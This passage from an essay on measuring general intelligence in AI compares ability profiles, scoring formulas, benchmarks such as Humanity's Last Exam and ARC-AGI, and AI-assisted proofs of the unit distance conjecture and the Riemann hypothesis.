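Their test follows the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of statistical work on human test scores and which underlies most major IQ tests. It covers ten broad abilities, each worth 10 points:

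| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics but none for storing memories, which includes tasks like recalling the name of someone the AI met the day before. It also scored zero on avoiding hallucinations, which are confident false statements. One sample question is about Napoleon's South African campaign, which never happened.

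Some of the lost points probably have more to do with vision than with thinking. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) reports that top models score 15 to 40 points higher on a visual IQ test when they get the puzzles as text, which puts them ahead of most people. Khoja is a co-author of the definition.

The published totals cover only the two models. Human averages exist for some individual tests. On part of a spatial reasoning test called SPACE, people average 88.9% and GPT-5 scored 70.8%. But nobody seems to have given the whole set to a group of adults, and few would probably score 100%. The sample questions include an integral and a musical rhythm to repeat. A lawyer who has forgotten calculus would lose two points, and a deaf professor would lose most of the ten for auditory processing. Hendrycks and colleagues say that 100% represents someone who has mastered everything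 tested, which is more than having a college degree. Their "well-educated adult" would therefore outscore most well-educated adults, though we don't know by how much.

The scores are also old. In August 2026 the project website of Hendrycks and colleagues still showed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Anyone can grade a newer model, because the definition consists of task descriptions instead of a fixed dataset, but two graders may give it different scores.

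The closest thing to an update is *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026), which estimates eight abilities on a different scale. Two Gemini 3 models scored highest overall. The better systems were better at nearly every ability, but all the systems had similar profiles. They were strong in factual memory, language and social cognition, and weak in planning, instrumental reasoning and object permanence (knowing that things still exist when out of sight).

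Khoja gives a 50% chance that some company will release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He and Hiscott expect ordinary engineering to close most of the gaps, but think long-term memory needs a breakthrough.

### A percentile for each faculty

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind framework, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) want to supply the missing human data. They also use ten abilities, which they call faculties: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving, and social cognition.

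They would give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to an AI and to a large representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. For each faculty, they would then report the percentage of people the AI outperforms. So far they have published profiles only for hypothetical systems, and they say good tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition are still scarce.

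According to the paper, an AI below the human median on even one faculty would show "significant cognitive weaknesses" and probably struggle in some real situations. An AI above the median on all ten faculties would probably do well in many situations, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten could match almost anyone in the sample. The paper also describes a stricter test, in which the AI must beat the highest human score on every faculty. This would be the best-per-task baseline applied to faculties instead of tasks. The paper uses percentiles instead because the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to estimate.

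Burnell and colleagues also write that an AI that lags behind humans in any faculty clearly can't match the generality of human intelligence. If lagging means scoring below the median, most humans can't match it either, because they lag in at least one faculty.

### One person in eleven

Half of all people are above the median on any one ability. If the ten abilities were independent, (1/2)¹⁰ of people, or 1 in 1,024, would be above the median on all of them.

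In reality, people who are good at one thing tend to be good at others. Suppose that the abilities follow a bell curve and that every pair has a correlation of 0.5, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means that they rise and fall together exactly. We can build such abilities by giving each person eleven independent random draws from the same bell curve. Ten of the draws, Z₁ to Z₁₀, belong to one ability each, and the person's abilities all share the eleventh, Z₀:

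Abilityᵢ = Zᵢ − Z₀

If each draw has a variance of 1, each ability has a variance of 2. Any two abilities share only Z₀, so their covariance is 1 and their correlation is 1/2, as required.

The median of each ability is zero, so a person is above the median on ability i when Zᵢ is larger than Z₀. They are above the median on all ten abilities exactly when Z₀ is the smallest of the eleven draws. Each draw is equally likely to be the smallest, so the chance is 1 in 11.

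By the same reasoning, 1 person in 11 is below the median on every ability. The other 9 in 11 are above it on some abilities and below it on others.

Burnell and colleagues say of the DeepMind profiles that an AI above the median on all ten faculties can match at least 50% of the sample. That is true for each faculty separately, but if the faculties have correlations of 0.5, 10 in 11 people would beat an AI exactly at the median on all ten in at least one of them. The claim about the 99th percentile holds up better. At most 1% of people could beat such an AI on each faculty, so at most 10% could beat it on at least one of the ten. With the same correlations, though, only about 1 person in 100,000 would be in the top 1% on all ten.

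Even a much lower bar would exclude many people. With the same correlations, about 40% of people would be in the bottom tenth of the population on at least one of the ten abilities, so they would fail a test that required an AI to have no serious weak spots.

### The average airman

Daniels, a US Air Force researcher, found a similar pattern in body sizes in *The "Average Man"?* (1952). He searched data on 4,063 flying personnel for men who were near the average on all of ten measurements useful for designing clothes. He counted a man as average on a measurement if he was within about 0.3 standard deviations of the mean, which is roughly the middle 25% to 30%. He went through the measurements one at a time and kept only the men who were still average. The last column below shows how many would have been left if the measurements had been unrelated, calculated from the number of men who were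 average on each.

| Measurements checked | Men still average | If unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Height | 1,055 | 1,055 |
| Chest added | 302 | 266 |
| Sleeve length added | 143 | 82 |
| Five measurements | 28 | 6 |
| Nine measurements | 2 | 0.05 |
| All ten | 0 | 0.01 |

Body measurements are correlated, so men dropped out more slowly than the last column predicts, but none were left at the end. Daniels checked 100 more measurements on one of the two men who lasted nine rounds. Only 62 of those measurements were in the middle 40% of the population.

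Daniels excluded men for being too large as well as too small, whereas nobody fails an ability test like DeepMind's by being too good. His study is therefore weak evidence that few people are competent at everything. It is better evidence that a profile made of ten averages describes nobody, so an AI at the median on every faculty wouldn't resemble a typical person. Daniels advised engineers to design for a range of sizes, because a doorway built for a man of average height would make about half the men stoop.

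### Why people's abilities go together

A correlation of 0.5 is plausible for people, if a little high. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, notes that scores on different mental tests are nearly always positively correlated, and that a single combined score typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation between people. For ten abilities with equal correlations r, that share is:

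Share = (1 + 9r) / 10

So r is between about 0.33 and 0.56, which means between 1 in 23 and 1 in 9 people would be above the median on all ten.

Psychologists disagree about why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Charles Spearman, who described the pattern in 1904, proposed that one general ability underlies performance on all the tests, and later researchers have linked this ability to the speed or efficiency of the brain. A second theory is that each test draws on many small mental processes, some of which other tests also use. A third is that abilities help each other develop, as when a child with a large vocabulary learns more from reading. Under all three theories, a healthy adult is unlikely to be excellent at mathematics but unable to form memories.

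AI models' scores are correlated even more strongly. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, compared 96 versions and settings of AI models on twelve benchmarks and found that every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor explained 75% of the variation among 156 models. Earlier studies described in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) found average correlations of 0.56 and 0.73.

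Some of this correlation arises because newer models are better at almost everything. When Krakauer removed the trend over time from a set of 19 models, the average correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.71, which is still higher than is usual for people. He also found signs that models have been specialising since late 2024, when developers began releasing models trained to reason at length. The general factor accounted for 92% of the variation in one group of earlier models and 64% in the latest group, though the latest group had only four models.

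A model can have weak spots even when scores on different abilities are highly correlated. The correlation means that a model that beats other models at one thing usually beats them at the rest, but not that it is as good as people at all of them. Comparing models with each other won't reveal a gap they all share. For example, GPT-5 equalled or beat GPT-4 on every ability in the table, but both scored zero for storing memories.

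This is why the same test score can justify different conclusions about a person and an AI. If a stranger solves a hard integral, we can safely assume that they will remember doing it tomorrow. GPT-5 could solve the same integral but would not remember it the next day. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) argues that, for this reason, our intuitions are badly wrong about how AI's performance carries over from one task to another.

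### Average, geometric mean or minimum

How much a weak spot matters to the final score depends on the formula. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to the plain average used by Hendrycks and colleagues because it lets strength in one ability make up fully for the absence of another. He considers a whole family of means instead. For scores s₁ to sₙ:

Mₚ = [ (1/n) Σᵢ sᵢᵖ ]^(1/p)

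With p = 1, this is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores count for more. At p = 0, the formula becomes the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the n scores. As p goes to minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score.

The choice can reverse a comparison. Take the invented AI that scored 90 in law, 90 in medicine and 15 in physics, and the generalist who scored 50 in each:

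| | Average | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven AI | 65 | 49.5 | 15 |
| Generalist | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| GPT-5, ten abilities | 57 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 without memory storage | 63 | 58 | 30 |

The AI wins easily on the average, loses very narrowly on the geometric mean and loses badly on the minimum. GPT-5's geometric mean is zero only because it scores zero on memory storage. Leaving that ability out would raise the geometric mean to 58, close to its average.

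Fourati reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5, rather than zero, because he replaces zeros with one-millionth of full marks. He also used an earlier version of the scores, which added up to 58%. With the current scores, his method gives about 15%. Replacing the zero with 1% of full marks instead would give 39%. No memory test is precise enough to distinguish between these two values, so the 16% doesn't mean much.

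Fourati's preferred measure averages Mₚ over p from −1 to 1, which gives 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4. This average is more stable, since treating the zero as a real zero lowers GPT-5's score only to about 22%. He chose the range so that weak spots would count without reducing the whole score to zero. That is reasonable, but a different range would give a different score. He also notes that GPT-5 scored 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, which is closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak support for his measure, because the two scales have little to do with each other and models have since scored above 95% on ARC-AGI-2.

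The formula also affects which abilities developers have most reason to improve. Raising GPT-5's memory storage score from 0 to 30% would add 3 points to its average, the same as a 30-point gain in any other ability, but it would raise its geometric mean from 0 to 54.

A harder problem for the strict formulas is how finely to divide the abilities. GPT-5 scored 70% on on-the-spot reasoning, which has five parts. It scored zero on one of them, working out an unstated rule from feedback, so Fourati's geometric mean of the five parts is only about 5%. Scoring the parts of an ability separately can never raise the minimum and will usually lower it. This applies to people too. Einstein would do well on a test of language, but badly on Mandarin if it were scored separately. Burnell and colleagues avoid this by requiring mastery of only one language and counting any others as knowledge. With a fine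 enough list, everyone has a zero somewhere, so "no weak spots" is a meaningful requirement only once people agree on the list.

Hendrycks et al. and Fourati both warn against relying on a single number. Hendrycks et al. recommend publishing the full profile of scores, because an AI that scored 90% overall but had no long-term memory would still have a kind of amnesia.

### Gaps that disable

The amnesia example is also the best answer to the point about Mandarin. A physicist who knows no law can still do physics, can ask a lawyer, and could study law. An AI that can't store memories has the same problem in every field and can't overcome it by learning.

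Suppose that the AI that scored 65 in law, medicine and physics fails every task that depends on remembering something from last month. If m is the share of such tasks in each field, and it does as well as before on the rest, its score in each field is:

65 × (1 − m)

This falls below the generalist's 50 once m exceeds about 23%. If the AI had known no physics at all, it would have lost its physics score but kept the other two.

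People can often work around their weaknesses. *Cognitive Dark Matter* gives the example of a student who procrastinates, gets a D on a midterm and then works twice as hard. AI developers also work around weaknesses, for example by letting a model reread a long record of earlier work or search the web. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they hide weaknesses without fixing them. Rereading everything takes a lot of computation, and in their view it stops working when a task takes days or weeks.

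Burnell and colleagues are more permissive. They measure what a system can do, whatever the mechanism, and would test it together with its built-in tools. An AI with an excellent filing system could then score well on memory, if the people in the sample could take notes too. This seems the better approach for predicting how useful an AI will be, because usefulness depends so much on workarounds. GPT-6 Astra, for example, did far better on ARC-AGI-3 in the setup that preserved its reasoning between moves.

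Some gaps matter much less than poor memory. GPT-5 lost points for rhythm and musical judgment, which few jobs require, and a deaf lawyer can have a distinguished career. Burnell and colleagues expect an AI that plans badly to struggle with long tasks, and one with poor social understanding to struggle in complicated dealings with people. But they acknowledge that researchers have yet to show how much each faculty matters in practice.

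A memory gap like amnesia is also better evidence that an AI can't do a job than that it isn't intelligent. A person with severe amnesia may be unable to work or live alone, but we don't usually conclude that they've lost their general intelligence. Someone who says an AI lacks general intelligence because of the same gap needs another reason to treat the two differently.

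## Whether knowledge of every field counts as ability

A language model can discuss calculus, contract law and hummingbird anatomy because its developers trained it on text about all three. Much of its lead over any one person on a broad test comes from this training. The physicist in the invented table scores 30 in law mainly because physicists don't study law, so the one-person comparison may largely measure how much the person has read and how much text the model was trained on.

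### Skill that developers can buy

In 2019 Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that intelligence is efficiency in acquiring skills, and that skills are only its product. Developers can give a program almost any level of skill at a known task by building in knowledge of the task or adding training data. Chollet imagines a program that stores a vast number of situations from a video game, each with a good move, and handles a new situation by looking up the most similar one. With enough stored situations it could master the game, but it would be useless at anything else.

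In Chollet's view, we are right to think a strong chess player is intelligent, because nobody is born knowing chess and the player must have learned it using abilities that would have worked for many other subjects. We can't infer the same about a machine that became good at chess in some other way. IBM's engineers learned how to build a chess program by building Deep Blue, but researchers learned very little about human thought from it.

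Chollet's measure therefore takes into account what a system needed in order to become good. For a system that reaches a given level of skill, a simplified version is:

Intelligence = average over tasks of [ generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience) ]

Priors are the relevant knowledge a system starts with, and experience is the relevant information it takes in while learning. Generalisation difficulty is how far the task goes beyond what the system has encountered.

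Chollet's measure can reverse the result of a one-person comparison. Suppose that the invented generalist and AI can both reach a score of 50, that the questions go equally far beyond what each has studied, and that the AI needed a thousand times as much relevant text to reach that score. By this measure, the generalist is a thousand times as intelligent, even though the AI's final score is 65.

Chollet accepts that performance is the right measure when the only aim is to get the task done. A tenant who wants a lease explained has no reason to care how many leases the AI has read. But Chollet objects to treating the score as evidence of what the system could learn next.

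François Chollet designed the first ARC puzzles to need only knowledge close to what people are born with, so that neither people nor machines could do better by having read more. Aguilera Briones warns that this may tie the definition of intelligence too closely to one kind of puzzle, so that the benchmark measures a talent for such puzzles instead of general intelligence.

People no longer have the advantage they once had on those puzzles. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra used about half as many moves as the median person who finished. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that the organisers caution that closed, predictable games don't capture the open-ended real world. The scoring also doesn't account for what the model learned in training. The result is strong evidence that the model learns new games quickly, but it doesn't show how efficient the model is by Chollet's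 full measure.

### Fitting the questions to the people

To limit the role of knowledge in its FrontierMath competition, Epoch AI chose seven problems within reach of strong undergraduates and matched the other sixteen to the participants' specialties. It wanted to compare reasoning, and it considered AI systems already far more knowledgeable than any mathematician.

Epoch AI acknowledges that this choice helped the humans. It thought AI was very likely ahead of people on the full benchmark, even in 2025, if the goal wasn't specifically to compare reasoning. The close result at MIT therefore came from a contest that had removed much of the AI's advantage.

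That is a sensible design for a test of reasoning, but knowledge and reasoning are hard to separate in mathematics. Someone who doesn't know the right theorem may have to rediscover it, which can take pages of argument. Matching problems to the competitors' specialties also keeps their knowledge in the test while excluding some of the model's.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), by contrast, covers more than a hundred subjects. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), by the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the exam's contributors, reports that nearly 1,000 experts from 50 countries wrote its 2,500 questions. One question asks how many paired tendons a particular hummingbird bone supports, and another asks for a translation of a Roman tombstone inscription. Mathematics makes up 41% of the exam.

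The organisers tested each proposed question on leading models and rejected any that the models could answer. About 13,000 questions from more than 70,000 attempts passed this test, and human reviewers then cut the number further. This selection partly explains the low early scores. GPT-4o got 2.7% and o1 got 8.0%, while GPT-5, released after the exam became public, got 25.3%.

Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had scored 48.4% on Humanity's Last Exam by February 2026, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026). Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard* lists 55.5% for Claude Fable 5, an earlier model than Fable 5.2, on the 2,158 questions without images. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, its main index now uses a version called HLE-Diamond, whose scores aren't directly comparable with those from the full exam.

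The exam has no good human baseline. The main text of the paper gives scores for eight models and none for people. Live Science reports that human experts score around 90% in their own domains but cites no study for the figure. If the figure is right, it combines the scores of different specialists. Neuroscience News' *Humanity's Last Exam* says no single human could pass the whole exam.

We can make a rough estimate of what one person would score. Multiple-choice questions with at least five options make up 24% of the exam, so guessing at those and leaving the rest blank would earn at most about 5%. A mathematician who answered 90% of the mathematics questions correctly and guessed elsewhere would score:

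0.41 × 90 + 0.59 × 5 ≈ 40%

A chemist who did equally well in chemistry, which is 7% of the exam, would score about 11% overall. The estimate for the mathematician is generous, since hardly anyone could answer 90% of research-level questions across all of mathematics. Fable 5 would score well above both but far below the specialists' 90%.

A high score can come from knowledge, reasoning or both. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)* (2025) says the exam tests breadth of knowledge and depth of reasoning, the latter as in its hardest mathematical problems. A question about the mythical Jason's maternal great-grandfather mostly tests memory. But the models' accuracy rose with the length of their output, up to about 16,000 tokens, and writing more would hardly help if the questions required only recall. Accuracy fell beyond that length, perhaps because the models wrote most on the hardest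 questions.

"Humanity's Last Exam" concludes that a high score would demonstrate expert-level performance on questions with definite, checkable answers, but would not by itself show that a model could do research on its own or had reached AGI. Researchers have to decide which questions to ask, which the exam does not test because it supplies the questions.

The early models also often gave high figures for wrong answers when asked how confident they were, and even GPT-5 had a calibration error of 50%. A chemist faced with the tombstone would usually know to ask someone else. Broad knowledge is less useful when the user can't tell which parts of it to trust.

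### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

The best argument for counting breadth as ability is that one mind can combine the things it knows. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, read published papers and found a possible treatment for Raynaud's syndrome, a condition in which people lose circulation in their fingers and toes when they get cold.

One group of papers reported that patients with Raynaud's tend to have unusually thick blood and platelets that clump easily. Another group reported that fish oil makes blood flow more freely and platelets less likely to clump. Neither group cited the other. Swanson combined their findings and proposed that fish oil might help these patients. In 1989 a small controlled trial found that it improved tolerance of cold in patients whose Raynaud's was not caused by another disease, but not in the others.

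The specialists had all the facts, but the idea needed somebody who had read both literatures. This matters for the best-per-task baseline, which combines people's scores without combining their knowledge. With F fields, the number of pairs of fields is:

F × (F − 1) / 2

A hundred specialists who each know one field can together answer questions in all hundred, but none of them knows both fields in any of the 4,950 possible pairs. Someone who knows three fields covers three pairs, and an AI that knows all hundred covers all 4,950. The specialists could talk to each other, but covering every pair would take 4,950 conversations, and they would have to recognise the useful fact when a colleague mentioned it.

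On this argument, breadth can give a system an ability that no panel of separate specialists has, however well they score, but only if the system uses the pairs.

### Patel's question

Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh's Question* (2025) quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asking a scientist why AI models that had memorised almost all human knowledge apparently hadn't made a single new connection that led to a discovery. Patel thought a moderately intelligent person who knew that much would notice that two symptoms had related causes and see a cure.

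The economist Alex Tabarrok, who wrote the post, had joked in 2023 that models probably had made such connections and nobody had asked for them. By 2025 he was less sure, and Patel said he had heard no good answers. Goedecke considered whether models needed to do physical experiments, but pointed out that this wouldn't explain the lack of progress in mathematics. He also suggested that nobody might have built the right software around the models yet to help them produce ideas.

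Gwern's *LLM Daydreaming* suggested two differences between models and researchers. A model stops learning after training, so it can't build on its own discoveries. Gwern compared this to severe amnesia, and knew of no one with that condition who had produced a major new idea. Models also work only when given a task, whereas people's minds wander and sometimes connect things they weren't thinking about.

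As a remedy, Gwern proposed a program that repeatedly picks two facts at random, asks a model for a connection between them, and has another model judge the result. The program would add good ideas to the store of facts, where they could combine with others. Nearly all pairs are useless, so the search would be expensive. A million facts make about 500 billion pairs, which would take about 16,000 years to check at one pair per second. Gwern guessed that such a search could make a model up to twenty times as expensive to run, and that few users would pay for it.

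If Gwern is right, ordinary use of a model mostly wastes the advantage of knowing every field. The 2026 results show what can happen when someone gives a model a hard question and enough computing power to search for an answer.

### The unit distance problem

Nobody has solved an open problem, so the best human score on it is zero and a correct solution passes the strictest human bar for that task. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had settled a famous open problem. Paul Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Points placed one unit apart in a row give n − 1 pairs, and a well-chosen square grid gives slightly more. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better than the grid.

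The model disproved the conjecture by finding arrangements with at least n^(1+ε) pairs, where ε is a fixed number above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin estimates, according to The Decoder, that this gives about 1% more pairs per point each time the number of points doubles, which corresponds to an ε of about 0.014. The true maximum is still unknown, and the best upper limit, from 1984, is about n^(4/3).

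In *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and seven other mathematicians explain the proof and give their opinions of it. Erdős's grid corresponds to a simple number system, and the model replaced that system with a sequence of increasingly complicated ones from algebraic number theory. According to Thomas Bloom, a good mathematician could have found this only by spending serious time on the problem, trying to disprove what nearly everyone believed, thinking other number systems worth exploring, and knowing enough advanced number theory to see that suitable ones exist. If one mathematician in ten met each condition, and the conditions were independent, only one in 10,000 would meet all four.

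Breadth accounts for the last condition, but the others have more to do with patience. Jacob Tsimerman had the necessary background and had briefly looked for a counterexample. He had even considered using increasingly complicated number systems, but found the approach daunting and knew that it often fails. Sawin explains that it looked unpromising because any single number system gives essentially the same count as Erdős's grid, so a mathematician who tried a few would see no reason to continue. Scientific American notes that people were unlikely to follow such a tedious route without some hint of success.

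Arul Shankar examined the model's written reasoning. The model went quickly through ideas from many parts of mathematics, mostly looking for a counterexample, and became methodical once it reached the crucial idea. Shankar credits it with original and ingenious ideas. This is hard to reconcile with the picture of a program that looks up the nearest stored case, which Chollet applied to the deep learning systems of 2019.

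Melanie Matchett Wood believes that a similar group of experts would also have found a counterexample if somebody had assembled them to look for one and they had spent about as long looking as they did studying the model's proof. But nobody had a reason to assemble them. If she is right, the model did what a well-chosen team could have done, and its breadth meant that nobody had to know in advance which experts to invite. Her claim is hard to test now that everyone has seen the answer, and Tsimerman warns that it is always tempting to call a finished proof obvious.

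### How far search can go

Timothy Gowers, another of the nine, suggests a way to think about how much of the work search can do. Suppose that an expert needs k bits of hints to find a proof, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question, and then time t to complete it. Without the hints, the expert could try every possible combination, so a rough measure of difficulty is:

2^k + t

Each missing bit of hints doubles the number of routes to search. A system that can try a thousand times as many routes as a person can therefore do without only about ten more bits, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Knowledge helps differently, by making some hints unnecessary, since an expert who already knows the relevant papers doesn't need anyone to point to them.

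The hint "Look for a counterexample" is nominally one bit, but Gowers says it carried more information here because so few people doubted the conjecture. He guesses that the unit distance proof needed few hints, and that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof of a related Erdős problem would have needed many more because it used several surprising ideas. He thinks AI had a distinct advantage on problems like this one because it has encyclopaedic knowledge and has time to try unlikely ideas.

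These accounts give most of the credit to the combination of breadth and patience. Tsimerman's knowledge wasn't enough without more patience, and a patient person would still have needed to know the number theory. The proof did not need a deep new theory, but Gowers also bet that AI would soon solve many problems that would be harder to dismiss as easier than expected.

### The Riemann hypothesis

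That bet looked good within six months. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic working with the company's model Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859, is about the zeros of a function that describes how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, and independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day.

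Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who said in March that such problems are prized partly because a solution should require either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Finding a new connection would be the kind of thing Swanson did, while inventing a new type of mathematics would be evidence of depth.

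Nobody yet knows which of these the proof contains. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* quotes Kevin Buzzard, one of those who verified the proof, as saying that mathematicians know it is correct but don't know what it is. Claude's explanation in ordinary language is more than a quarter of a million pages long, and Alpöge chose not to release it. James Maynard thought it was too early to say how much of the proof was new theory, but said it seemed to use "an awful lot of mathematics".

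The quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that an OpenAI model proved in October, provides better evidence for breadth. Jonathan Keating told the paper that this proof used many things people had toyed with but had lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put together. At first glance, he thought Claude's proof had completely different ingredients.

Claude also had expert help. In a news report reproduced in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, Steven Strogatz compared Alpöge and Claude to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse, because Alpöge seemed to have been central to choosing which ideas to explore. The unit distance model, by contrast, produced its proof in one attempt. But Alpöge wrote that Claude far outpaced him near the end, and The Standard's *Anthropic researcher says Claude solved math's greatest riddle* reports that he had not yet mastered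 all the mathematics in the proof.

A human specialist may have proved the same result at about the same time. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, a Stanford professor released a 900-page draft proof by Alessandro Masullo, who had worked on it for almost 12 years without AI. Masullo's former supervisor, Brian Conrad, called it credible and without major gaps, but mathematicians are still checking it. If it holds up, one person found a proof through long work on a single problem, using a completely different approach. The best human score would then be zero more because of who published first than because of what people could do.

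Eugenia Cheng objects that the AI's proof isn't mathematics at all. The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* quotes her comparing it to flying a helicopter to the top of Everest and calling it mountaineering. The comparison is fair if the aim of mathematics is for people to understand why something is true. But the Riemann hypothesis now has a proof that other mathematicians can rely on.

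### Beyond solved problems and mathematics

A list of open problems excludes everything people have already solved, while First Proof included only solved problems. Solving an open problem therefore shows that an AI can do something no person had done, but it doesn't show that the AI would beat a mathematician on a fair sample of problems.

The number of failures matters too. Daniel Litt, one of the nine commentators on the unit distance proof, notes that the best autonomous results came from running AI on whole lists of problems, and it solved some of them. Wood adds that a single success doesn't show how often AI has claimed a proof and been wrong. OpenAI published 706 results at once in October, but calculating a success rate also requires the number of problems it tried.

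These cases only partly answer Patel's question. He expected a knowledgeable mind to notice connections without being told where to look, but in each case the models found new approaches to a problem people had posed decades earlier. That is strong evidence that they can combine what they know, but weaker evidence that they would have thought to ask a new question, such as the one about fish oil.

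Other fields may also be hard for AI in ways that mathematics isn't. Understanding AI raises the possibility that models could solve the toughest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. A mathematician or a proof checker can check a proof without an experiment, so a system can make many wrong attempts before it finds a correct one. Swanson's idea had to be tested in patients, and a model that proposed a thousand such treatments would need a thousand trials or a very good way of choosing among them.

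Medical findings are also less reliable than theorems. If the link from fish oil to blood and the link from blood to Raynaud's each independently had a 70% chance of being right, the chance that both were right would be 49%. Longer chains would be even less likely to hold, and reading more papers wouldn't help much if nobody had checked the links.
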